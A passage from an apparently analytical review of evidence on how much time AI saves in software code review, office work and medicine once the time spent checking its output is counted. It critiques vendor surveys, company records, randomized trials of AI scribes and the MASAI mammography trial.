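Respondents also chose the two most helpful remedies from those they had used or seen. The last column below divides the share who chose a remedy by the share who had used or seen it.

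| Remedy | Had used or seen it | Chose it as one of the two most helpful | Chosen, as a share of those who had used or seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% | 66% |
| Authors explain the intent and decisions behind it | 36% | 26% | 72% |
| Teams write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% | 48% |
| Managers encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% | 59% |
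| Authors ask for review only when the change is ready | 41% | 15% | 37% |
| Training, or sessions for sharing knowledge and tools | 12% | 10% | 83% |

Both favourites give some of the checking back to the author, who loses part of the time AI saved. This should still save time overall if the author can find a fault faster than a reviewer who is new to the change. A reviewer is still needed, though, because authors tend to miss problems that a second person would see.

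Training comes low in the published ranking largely because few people had come across it, but most people who had encountered it put it in their top two. That doesn't prove it works better than the other remedies, since someone who has seen only two will probably choose both. The rankings also reflect opinions about what helped, and Newman and colleagues did not test whether any remedy reduced checking time or the number of escaped defects.

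### Does it help to have AI review the code?

In the survey, 82% of reviewers had used AI for code review, most often to understand a change or decide where to look. Of those, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse, while 68% said it had made them faster at reviewing and 11% said slower. Yet they reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews than reviewers who had never used AI.

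People with more to review have more reason to try AI review, so it could be saving them time despite this result. Suppose AI cuts an average review from 30 minutes to 15. A developer with 30 reviews a week starts using it and now spends 7.5 hours on them instead of 15. A colleague with 10 reviews a week doesn't use it and spends 5 hours. In a survey, the developer using AI would report more review time than the colleague, even though AI had halved it. One interviewee built a review agent after realizing that reviews could otherwise fill an eight-hour day.

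AI could also be adding to reviewers' workload. More than half of respondents said that AI reviews missed important issues at least half the time, and about as many said the comments were too long or complex that often. A reviewer who reads both the AI's comments and the code may save no time. Asking people how much harder review has become doesn't show whether AI is responsible, because those whose workload grew fastest may have been the first to adopt it. A company could measure the effect of AI reviews by randomly choosing which pull requests get one, timing the human reviewers and auditing the merged code for defects.

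Records of what projects merged have the same weakness. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, looked at AI-written pull requests that had received comments but no formal decision. Projects merged 45% of the 281 that only AI had commented on and 68% of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. Poor feedback from the AI might explain the gap, or people might have ignored the changes they didn't want, leaving AI as the only reviewer.

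### A company that doubled its output

Surveys don't establish how much reviewing people actually do. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) examined a mid-sized software company's records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

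The company roughly reached its goal in the tenth month. Developers chose when and how much to use AI, so other changes may have contributed. He et al. more cautiously estimate that AI use raised each adopter's output by about 46%.

Compared with early 2025, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, or about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

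Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives a rough estimate of how review changed. The number of pull requests that received a written human comment rose by about two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Because so many bypassed human review, each reviewer covered about 60% more pull requests than before, rather than twice as many. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment. Some reviewers may have read the code carefully before approving it, but the records can't show whether they did.

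When humans did review AI-written pull requests, the time from first human review to merge was also about 20% longer than for other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. This elapsed time includes waiting, so it is a poor measure of how long anyone spent reading.

The company saw no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written code was not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. But people can only reverse or fix a fault they have noticed, and fewer people were reading the code. He and colleagues accept that their measures miss many defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Without a count of escaped defects, we can't tell whether the company saved checking time safely or only put off dealing with the defects.

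### What open-source records add

Xu and colleagues saw an early version of this shift after Copilot arrived in 2021, when each core developer did about 10 more reviews a year and made 164 fewer commits, a larger drop than the extra reviews could account for. Developers also made 2.4% more follow-up commits after submitting the same number of pull requests. Song, Agarwal and Wen (2024) found in *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* that Copilot lengthened reviews of code by both core and occasional contributors.

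Some of the time spent checking code comes long after the merge. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) compared open-source projects that adopted the Cursor editor with similar projects that did not. The adopters' code became about 9% more complex than that of projects developing in a similar way. As complexity and warnings from automatic code checkers built up, they slowed later work. But complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel the whole gain in speed from Cursor, so a 9% rise would cancel only a small part of it.

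Coding agents can now submit whole pull requests, and the evidence on how people review them is contradictory. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests in the same GitHub projects. People took part in reviewing about 30% of all the agents' pull requests and 31% of all the human ones. Among pull requests that got any review, the share reviewed only by people differed much more, at 8% for agents' and 25% for human ones, but those figures exclude the many that had both human and AI reviewers.

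The difference is more in what people wrote. About a quarter of human comments on the agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with 2% of those on human changes. Telling an agent to try again may take seconds, but the reviewer then has to check another version.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed projects over time. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14%, the usual rate for human-written work. At the company He and colleagues studied, by contrast, people were letting more code through unread.

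Part of the disagreement is about who counts as a reviewer. In 40% of cases, the only person who examined an agent's pull request was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. Agarwal and colleagues show that agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. Counting the developer as the author seems closer to the purpose of review, which is to have somebody else check the code.

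Findings on merge times also conflict. Agarwal and colleagues found that projects merged agents' changes several times faster than human ones, with less discussion. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also reports faster merges, but more comments for four of the five agents it covers. It suggests that agents' changes may be smaller and more focused. A study by He and colleagues, which adjusted for the size of changes, found that AI-written ones took longer to merge.

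Companies that sell tools to software teams publish similar data. Newman and colleagues cite a 2025 report by one of them, Faros AI, among their evidence that pull requests are growing faster than people can review them. Faros sells software for measuring engineering teams, so it benefits when managers worry about such bottlenecks. *Vibe Coding* cites a 441% increase in code-review time from team-level records. If this is elapsed time, as it usually is in such records, much of the increase could be time that pull requests spent waiting for review.

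### Companies that merge code no person has read

A few teams have stopped reviewing code altogether. The best-known example is StrongDM, which makes security software. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) sets out the company's rules, including "Code must not be reviewed by humans". People supply specifications and scenarios describing what the software should do, and agents write, test and revise the code until it behaves as required. People at StrongDM still spend time on quality, but by describing the right result instead of reading code.

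This way of working also costs money. McCarthy, the company's chief technology officer, says a team that spends less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI usage has room for improvement. At the $150 an hour that METR paid in its first trial, $1,000 would pay for almost seven hours of a developer's time. By April 2026, the company in the paper by He and colleagues was spending $856 per developer per month on Claude Code.

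A team at OpenAI built a product in which AI wrote every line of code. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, says the product has daily users inside the company and some outside testers. He estimates that it took about a tenth of the time needed to write it by hand, but nobody built the same product by hand for comparison. According to an account of an interview with Lopopolo by Tessl, a company that sells tools for coding agents, pull requests began to arrive faster than the team could review them when a third engineer joined. The team therefore had to find another way to be confident in the code's quality, but a shortage of reviewers isn't evidence that the code needs less review.

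Meta has taken a more cautious approach, which gives better evidence on results. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system that reviews and merges simpler changes automatically and sends riskier ones to people. It has handled hundreds of thousands of changes, which developers reverted a third as often as other changes. But Meta had selected them for being low-risk, so they would probably have caused less trouble under any kind of review. A more useful result is that safety did not get worse when Meta automated more changes by raising the risk limit from the 25th to the 50th percentile.

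In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that most software could do without human review because agents can already meet every stated goal of code review, faster and on a larger scale than people. He would keep human review for lasting decisions about a system's structure, for security-critical code in regulated systems, and for changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen.

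This overlaps with current practice among Newman and colleagues' respondents, most of whom say they have moved towards design and intent. The disagreement is about whether people can still judge a design well once they stop reading the code. One interviewee didn't want to hand reviewing over to an agent because reviewing was his main way of learning what was happening in the product. Developers who lose that knowledge may be slower to fix a serious fault, and a measurement of time up to the merge would miss that delay.

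Someone also has to be responsible for such a fault. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach upends the usual way of assigning responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it. By contrast, according to Newman and colleagues, guidelines from the security organization OWASP and the Debian software project require a person to review every pull request, partly so that a human remains responsible for it.

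## Office workers' own estimates of time saved and time spent correcting

Few offices record who checked a memo or how long the check took, so the best-known figures on checking come from surveys of workers. Software companies sponsored three of the most quoted: Workday's *Beyond Productivity*, Foxit's *Research Finds 89% of Executives Say AI Boosts Productivity* (2026) and *The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026), which Glean published.

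| Sponsor | Who answered | Time saved per week | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | 3,200 people at companies with at least $100 million in revenue, half of them directors or above (November 2025) | 1 to 7 hours for 85% of employees | 37% of the time saved |
| Foxit | 400 executives and 1,000 other desk-based staff in the US and UK (published March 2026) | Executives 4.6 hours, staff 3.6 hours | Executives 4 h 20 min, staff 3 h 50 min |
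| Glean | 6,000 full-time computer-based workers in the US, UK and Australia (December 2025 to January 2026) | 11 hours | 6.4 hours |

Each sponsor sells a remedy for the problem it describes. Workday (2026), which makes software for personnel and finance departments, attributes the corrections to "one-size-fits-all AI tools" and presents its own AI as the alternative, but reports no comparison of the two. In *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026), Glean attributes much of the lost time to AI that lacks context about the worker's company, and its product supplies that context. Foxit sells AI tools for PDFs and other documents and calls for tools that need less validation.

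Outside research firms ran the Workday and Foxit surveys, and academics from several universities co-wrote Glean's report, so people's answers may have been recorded accurately. The figures the companies calculated from those answers are less reliable.

### A gain of 16 minutes or a loss of 14

Foxit's respondents estimated how much time AI saves them each week and how long they spend validating its output. Foxit then subtracted one average from the other:

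executives: 276 minutes saved − 260 minutes validating = +16 minutes

other staff: 216 minutes saved − 230 minutes validating = −14 minutes

TechRadar's *How much time is AI really saving your workers?* reported the staff's loss as a gain of 14 minutes.

Each result is a small difference between two much larger estimates. If the executives saved 10% less time than they thought, they would have a net loss of 12 minutes a week. If the staff saved 10% more than they thought, they would have a net gain of 8 minutes. An error of 6% or 7% in the estimate of time saved would bring either result to zero, and the developers in METR's first trial misjudged their own speed by far more than that.

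The executives' average net saving of 16 minutes could also be a net loss once sampling error is considered. Foxit's release gives no margin of error, but if net savings had a standard deviation of three hours across the 400 executives, the 95% confidence interval would extend nearly 18 minutes either side of the average.

A larger problem is that the subtraction may count checking twice. Suppose a report takes three hours by hand and one hour with AI, including half an hour of checking. Someone asked how much time AI saved would reasonably answer two hours, and subtracting the half hour again would wrongly give an hour and a half. If every executive answered this way, their net saving by their own estimates would be the full 4.6 hours. It would be 16 minutes if they all considered only how quickly the draft appeared. Some executives would also have reviewed a colleague's draft if AI had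 not written one, so AI didn't add that part of their validation time.

### What counts as time lost

Workday asked people how much time AI personally saves them and how much time they spend clarifying, correcting or rewriting low-quality AI output "received from others". The 37% is the total time spent on those corrections divided by the total time saved. A reader of Workday's summary could easily mistake it for the share of their savings that people lose to fixing their own AI drafts. Quartz's *A Workday survey found AI saves time on paper* also leaves out that the faulty work came from other people.

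For a company as a whole, it makes sense to subtract the hours recipients lose from the hours senders save. But Workday did not ask separately about the time people spend checking their own drafts, and its question leaves out checks of colleagues' work that find nothing wrong. The calculation is also rough, because people chose ranges of hours and Workday used the midpoints.

Workday's claim that only 14% of employees consistently see a net gain is harder to accept. Workday sorted people into four groups by whether they saved a lot of time or a little, and whether they spent a lot of time on corrections or a little. The 14% appear to be those who saved a lot of time and spent little on corrections. Someone who saved six hours and spent three on corrections could fall outside that group and still have a net gain of three hours.

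Glean's 6.4 hours includes more than checking. Workers said they spent 2.3 hours giving AI the context it needed, 2.2 supervising its output, 1.7 debugging and 0.2 on other work such as switching tools. Only the supervision is clearly checking. Debugging is mostly rework, and providing context is part of instructing the AI. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* acknowledges that some of this work is worthwhile. People who said AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work spent 40% of their AI time on this work, compared with 33% for those who had gained little.

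It is unclear how much of the time spent with AI should be subtracted from the 11 hours. The 6.4 hours is 37% of that time, which implies a total of about 17 hours a week. If workers had already allowed for all 17 hours, they save 11 hours. If they had allowed for everything except the 6.4 hours, they save 4.6. But Glean also reports that AI automates 27% of people's output, and 27% of a 40-hour week is 10.8 hours, so the 11 hours may be the time that the automated work would have taken by hand. In that case, all 17 hours must be subtracted, and workers lose about 6 hours a week. Paul Leonardi, a co-author of the report, told the Miami Herald in *AI is cutting hours of office work* that most people don't realize how much time they spend working on the tools to get the savings they claim. That suggests he doesn't regard the 11 hours as a net figure.

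Time spent checking also depends on whether people check at all. In Glean's survey, 39% said they sometimes deliver AI-assisted work they haven't fully checked, and 41% said they sometimes deliver work they couldn't explain. The headline figure, that 69% of AI users deliver work they haven't verified or don't understand, is less useful because it also includes people who used a tool their employer had not approved.

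### Poor AI work passed to colleagues

Workday's question about work received from others resembles earlier research on "workslop." *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for AI-generated work that looks finished but doesn't help the recipient get the job done. BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers in August and September 2025. About 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month. According to Slashdot's *AI-Generated 'Workslop' Is Destroying Productivity*, recipients spent an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes on each incident. The researchers put the cost at $186 a month per employee, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000.

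The $9 million annual cost for 10,000 employees is consistent with the $186 monthly cost only if the $186 applies to the roughly 40% who received workslop, which averages to about $75 a month across all employees. If all 10,000 lost $186 a month, the total would be about $22 million a year.

Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, objects that the survey does not compare AI workslop with bad work done by people. He says he has received plenty of the latter and would certainly spend more than two hours a month fixing it. People who send careless AI drafts might have sent careless drafts anyway. The survey also relied on recipients' guesses about who or what wrote the work, because it asked about work they "believe is AI-generated" and that was unhelpful, low-quality or apparently done with too little effort. It did not ask how often colleagues had sent them good AI-assisted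 work or how much time they had saved by using AI themselves.

BetterUp has since partly answered the first objection by estimating how much time AI adds. It now puts the average at 1 hour and 51 minutes per incident, about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work without AI. By that estimate, AI adds less than a fifth of the total time. If the $186 covers all the time spent on workslop, the extra cost is only about $34 a month for each recipient. And if a sender saves an hour while the recipient loses an extra 20 minutes, together they still save 40 minutes.

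AI use seems to shift work to colleagues, though how much is uncertain. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described having to verify, shorten or redo AI output that the sender had not reviewed. One disliked being asked to check AI-written documents for accuracy because it felt like the sender was "subcontracting the work to ME". Another said they would be on guard for any future work from such a colleague. One bad document can therefore lead people to spend more time checking the sender's work long afterwards, as happens when code reviewers stop trusting a colleague's pull requests.

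*Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026), a follow-up article by BetterUp's researchers, attributes the problem to management rather than technology. BetterUp has a commercial interest in this explanation because it sells leadership coaching.

### Different questions, different savings

Surveys independent of vendors give lower figures. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 US adults in the summer of 2026. Of those in work, 45% used AI for their job at least monthly, and 33% said it saved them an hour or more a week. The 9% who reported saving eight hours or more a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. So about one AI user in five reported saving at least eight hours a week, whereas the average in Glean's survey was 11 hours. Glean's sample leans towards technology companies and senior staff, which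 may explain part of the gap.

*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026), a Bank of Korea study of 5,512 workers in May and June 2025, reports an even lower figure. Respondents listed their main tasks and said how AI had changed the weekly hours each one took, rather than giving one overall estimate. Among people who had used AI in the previous week, working time fell by 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half of these users reported almost no change.

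The same respondents estimated their current output, taking their output before AI as 100. The correlation between time saved and change in output was practically zero (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly used the saved time for leisure at work. The share of working hours that users spent on breaks and idle time rose by 1.3 percentage points, and people who saved more time were more satisfied with their work, even after allowing for changes in output.

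The correlation between reported time savings and output gains can be near zero even when AI makes people more productive. Suppose two workers both produce 10% more per hour with AI. One produces the same amount as before in 9% fewer hours, while the other works the same hours and produces 10% more. The worker who reports the larger time saving then reports the smaller increase in output. But the Korean result does undermine estimates of extra production that simply multiply hours saved by wages.

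Poor recall would also push the correlation towards zero, since both figures are people's own estimates. Oddly, 36.1% of users said their output had fallen. Many of them said they were not yet used to AI, but others may have misunderstood the question.

Surveys are better suited to finding out who checks AI output, how often people skip the check and which tasks they find most burdensome. Asking the same people the same question each year could also reveal a trend if their errors stay about the same. A question about net time saved would at least have to state whether the estimate should include checking and rework, and the survey would have to reach people who receive the work as well as those who send it. Even then, researchers would need to time some of the work to learn how far off the estimates are, as they would for METR's survey of technical workers.

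Workday calls its 37% figure an "AI tax", which implies a general rate. Karen Feigh, a Georgia Tech engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, argues in the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026) that even the trials don't establish a universal AI tax.

### What payroll and government records add

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to administrative records of pay and hours, which don't rely on workers' memories. They compared changes in pay and hours between workers who took up AI chatbots and workers who did not (difference-in-differences). Workers reported saving 3% of their time on average, but the researchers found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation, with confidence intervals that excluded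 effects larger than 1%.

Humlum and Vestergaard have since extended the analysis to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch, and retitled it *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). Effects larger than 2% are still unlikely. The result also holds for intensive users and for workers who reported large gains, according to a revised abstract of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*.

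Workers could be saving time even though the data show no effect on their pay or recorded hours. A salaried employee who finishes a report an hour early usually stays until the end of the day, and the employer's records look the same whether that hour goes into another report, a longer break or correcting a colleague's AI draft. Earnings rise only if the employer shares the gain. If the saving is 3% and employers pass on only part of it, pay could rise by less than 1%, which the Danish data could not distinguish from zero. The records are better evidence against large effects, such as employers cutting hours or raising pay in proportion to the 11 hours saved in Glean's survey. The data also end before most office workers had access to AI agents.

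Other studies use records that don't show who used AI. They instead compare occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could in principle do. Their results conflict. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found higher earnings in more exposed occupations and little or no effect on unemployment. It also summarizes a study of US payroll records in which employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs fell by about 6% between late 2022 and mid-2025, while employment among older workers in the same occupations grew. Employers may hire fewer beginners because AI saves experienced staff time, because they expect it to later, or for unrelated reasons. None of these records separates time spent producing work from time spent checking it.

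## Medicine: draft replies, visit notes and the reading of mammograms

Electronic health records, unlike payroll records, log when a clinician opens a patient's message, starts a reply or edits a note. Researchers can sometimes use these logs to time part of the checking without relying on anyone's memory. For some medical work, they can also find out later which errors the checking missed.

### Draft replies to patients' messages

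In 2023, UC San Diego Health began offering its physicians AI drafts of replies to patients. When a patient wrote about a refill, a test result, paperwork or a general question, a draft usually appeared within a minute, and the physician could start from it or write a reply from scratch. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, used the system's logs to time 10,679 replies. They randomly assigned 52 volunteers to get the drafts immediately or three weeks later, and compared the volunteers with 70 colleagues who did not get drafts.

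With drafts available, physicians spent 21.8% longer reading (confidence interval +5.2% to +41.0%). They spent 5.9% less time replying, but that difference could easily be chance (−16.6% to +6.2%). Before the drafts arrived, volunteers took a median of about 26 seconds to read a message and 70 to answer it. At those medians, the drafts added about 6 seconds of reading and removed about 4 seconds of replying, so the total hardly changed.

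The reading time ran from opening the message to clicking a reply button, so it included reading drafts that the physician then rejected. Tai-Seale and colleagues think physicians may also have been looking for invented content. Replying time also included some checking, because physicians edited the drafts after clicking. In one example, the draft told a patient with elbow pain that an X-ray might be necessary. The physician kept only the first sentence, explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much, and asked the patient to come in for an examination.

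Replies also became 17.9% longer. If patients benefit from the extra length, physicians produced better replies in about the same time, but the study did not survey patients or count errors in the replies physicians sent. One participant worried about missing inaccuracies when busy.

Later studies have not found a reliable time saving either. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025. In hospitals that tried the drafts, clinicians used few of them and nearly always had to edit those they used. Time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened. A reply that takes a minute and a half to write without AI leaves little time to save, as Yu and colleagues found with other short tasks.

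### Notes written from a recording

A visit note takes longer to write than a reply, so AI could save more time on it. An AI scribe records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the note, which the clinician reviews, edits and signs. Three randomized trials published or presented in 2025 and 2026 measured the effect on documentation time.

The largest trial took place at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), from November 2024 to January 2025. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, its competitor Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, describe a trial at the University of Wisconsin that randomized when each of 66 clinicians received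 Abridge's scribe. *The STREAMLINE Pilot Study on Time Reduction and Efficiency in AI-Mediated Logging* (2025) randomly assigned 45 primary-care clinicians to DAX or their usual methods.

| Trial and product | How much clinicians used it | Change in documentation time |
|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues, Nabla | 29.5% of visits | −9.5% per note (−17.2% to −1.8%) |
| Lukac and colleagues, DAX | 33.5% of visits | −1.7% per note (−9.4% to +5.9%) |
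| Afshar and Baumann, Abridge | Median 71% | −20 minutes per eight-hour day (−26 to −15) |
| *The STREAMLINE Pilot Study*, DAX | At least 70% of visits for 7 of 25 clinicians | −1.4 minutes per visit among those 7 (p = 0.38) |

In the UCLA trial, Nabla saved about 23 seconds per note relative to the control group. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the average time per note fell from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds in the Nabla group, while the control group became 18 seconds faster. Physicians used Nabla in fewer than a third of visits. If it saved time only on those visits, it saved about 78 seconds on each, but the trial can't confirm this because physicians chose when to use it.

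Wisconsin recruited clinicians willing to use the tool, which helps explain both the heavier use and the larger saving. The 20-minute figure excludes the most extreme 0.5% of observations, which the researchers attribute to the way they converted the logs to an eight-hour day. The STREAMLINE result is much weaker evidence, because its researchers picked the heaviest users after the trial had begun. Those seven users may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their speed.

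A larger study without random assignment found a saving similar to Wisconsin's. Rotenstein and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five US institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted AI scribes. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours, relative to their colleagues. Their total time in the record system fell by only 13.4 minutes. The 2.6-minute difference could be due to chance, or clinicians may have spent some of the saved time elsewhere in the record.

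### Where the editing time goes

All these figures are for total documentation time, and few studies time the editing separately. *For the record*, a review of the technology, cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Physicians at UCLA had taken about that long to write a whole note before the trial. Simulated visits differ too much from real ones for a direct comparison, but the figure shows how editing could use up most of the time saved.

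*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) compared how much each clinician edited AI-assisted notes and their other notes in 14 emergency departments. Clinicians typed 722 fewer characters in the assisted notes, but the median difference in editing time was only 0.17 minutes, with an interval from one minute less to about 1.5 minutes more.

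The scribe may still have saved time. The clock started only once a first draft existed, so for ordinary notes it left out the time spent writing that draft. Clinicians apparently took about as long to revise the AI's text as to revise their own. The clock also excluded any period of more than 60 seconds without keyboard or mouse activity, so the study could have missed some of the time physicians spent checking a draft by reading it.

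*Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, a study in a European health system, left out 138,196 notes that had no recorded edits. Some clinicians probably used these notes as they were, while others may have discarded them or corrected them later in the hospital's record system, where the researchers could not see the changes.

Some of the checking may move to the evening. At Providence, a US health system, clinicians spent less time on notes during the workday when they started using AI, but their after-hours time did not fall at first. Robyn Husa, a researcher there, told Healthcare Innovation that she suspects clinicians were reviewing the AI's notes after work (*Providence Continues to Measure Impact of Ambient AI on Its Clinicians*). After-hours time did fall later. In Rotenstein and colleagues' study it did not change significantly, according to ReachMD's *AI Scribes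 Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026). In Wisconsin it fell by an estimated 11 minutes a day, though the interval around that estimate reached zero.

A human scribe does some of the correcting before the physician sees the note, so replacing the scribe with AI can save money while giving the physician more work. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study of 710 emergency visits in which physicians using AI wrote more of the note themselves, and spent longer on it, than physicians with human scribes. In Wisconsin, the number of clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35 as AI spread, which cut costs by $4.4 million.

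### Feeling faster, and feeling less exhausted

Physicians' impressions of the time saved are no more reliable than programmers'. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) summarizes a study of 252 physicians, of whom 86.5% thought that an AI scribe had reduced their documentation time. Those physicians were no more likely than the others to have had a measured reduction. Heavier use was associated with less documentation time, by about 30 seconds per scheduled hour for each additional 10% of visits in which the scribe was used.

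The scribes' effect on exhaustion looks larger than their effect on time. In Wisconsin, 56.1% of clinicians had high work exhaustion without the scribe and 35.4% had it with the scribe. Burnout scores at UCLA improved by about 7% with either product, even though DAX saved no measurable time. Clinicians interviewed in Wisconsin said they could concentrate more on the patient and felt less mental strain.

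But clinicians knew whether they had the tool, and those who liked it may have answered more favourably. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* pools the available studies and also finds that results vary so much that another hospital could see no improvement in burnout.

### Errors a physician has to find

The time saved is worth less if physicians sign notes with errors in them. Physicians in the UCLA trial reported in a survey that clinically significant inaccuracies, most often omissions and wrong pronouns, occurred "occasionally", which doesn't give an error rate. The trial also recorded one mild safety event.

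For *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations, some recorded with actors and some written for the study, through three commercial scribes and examined the 565 resulting drafts for errors. AI models proposed possible errors, and two models then tried to refute each one. By this method, 31.3% of the drafts contained at least one significant error. Two of the scribes invented physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. Some of the errors would be less likely in a hospital that gives the scribe the patient's record. Leaving out invented identities and dates reduces the 31.3% to 24.8%.

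The share of drafts found to have an error depends heavily on how strict the reviewer's standard is, and ranged from 28% to 97% in a sample. A physician agreed with 20 of 21 errors that the AI reviewers had confirmed, but also judged that nine they had rejected were real. The 31.3% is therefore a strict count, and other standards would give a higher one.

These errors are in drafts, so they show how much reviewers have to catch rather than how much they miss. Omissions are particularly hard to catch because the physician has to remember something that isn't on the page. Older evidence on notes from speech recognition suggests that review helps a great deal but doesn't catch everything. *For the record* reports that review reduced the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

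Physicians make errors in their own notes too. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe company's comparison in which reviewers found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes from the same visits. None of the three randomized trials reported such a comparison for signed notes, so we can't calculate a break-even defect cost from them. But the savings are small enough that a few extra errors would matter. At 23 seconds saved per note, one extra escaped defect per hundred notes would cancel the savings if it led to 38 minutes of lost time. With 11 extra defects per hundred, three and a half minutes lost to each would be enough. A wrong drug allergy could do far more harm than the loss of 38 minutes.

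### Two more minutes for a better decision

AI can improve the quality of work even when it doesn't save time. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, physicians deciding how to manage patients' care reasoned better with GPT-4 but took longer. They spent about 802 seconds per case, compared with 690 for physicians who had only conventional resources. The adjusted difference was 119 seconds (17 to 221), or about 17% more time.

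Two extra minutes are worth spending on a better decision about whether to do a biopsy, but adding them to every reply about a prescription refill would more than double the physician's work. It is also unclear how much the physicians' review contributed, because GPT-4 alone scored about as well as physicians using it. Some of the gain might have come from spending longer on the case, which physicians without AI could also do.

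The benefit may not extend to other kinds of reasoning. In an earlier trial by the same group, summarized in *Augmentation or erosion*, physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnosis and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Mammograms: one reader or two

Breast cancer screening in Europe already has a formal check, because two radiologists normally read each mammogram. This takes a lot of specialist time, and the great majority of the women screened have no cancer. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could be used to select the scans that need a second reader.

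The AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022, and the analysis excluded 19 of them. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the readings and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within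 two years.

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The researchers counted readings rather than minutes. The Hospitalist reports that the team assumed a rate of 50 readings an hour for its interim results. At that rate, the reduction would save about 970 hours. Readings with AI would have to take almost 80% longer than readings without it to cancel that saving.

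### Why the trial can support less checking

Finding more cancers at screening would not by itself have shown that dropping the second reader was safe, because radiologists might have found more of the cancers that the AI marked while missing others that a second person would have noticed. Counting interval cancers tests for such misses, since these cancers are diagnosed later whether or not the original reader was careful. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* notes that they also tend to be more aggressive.

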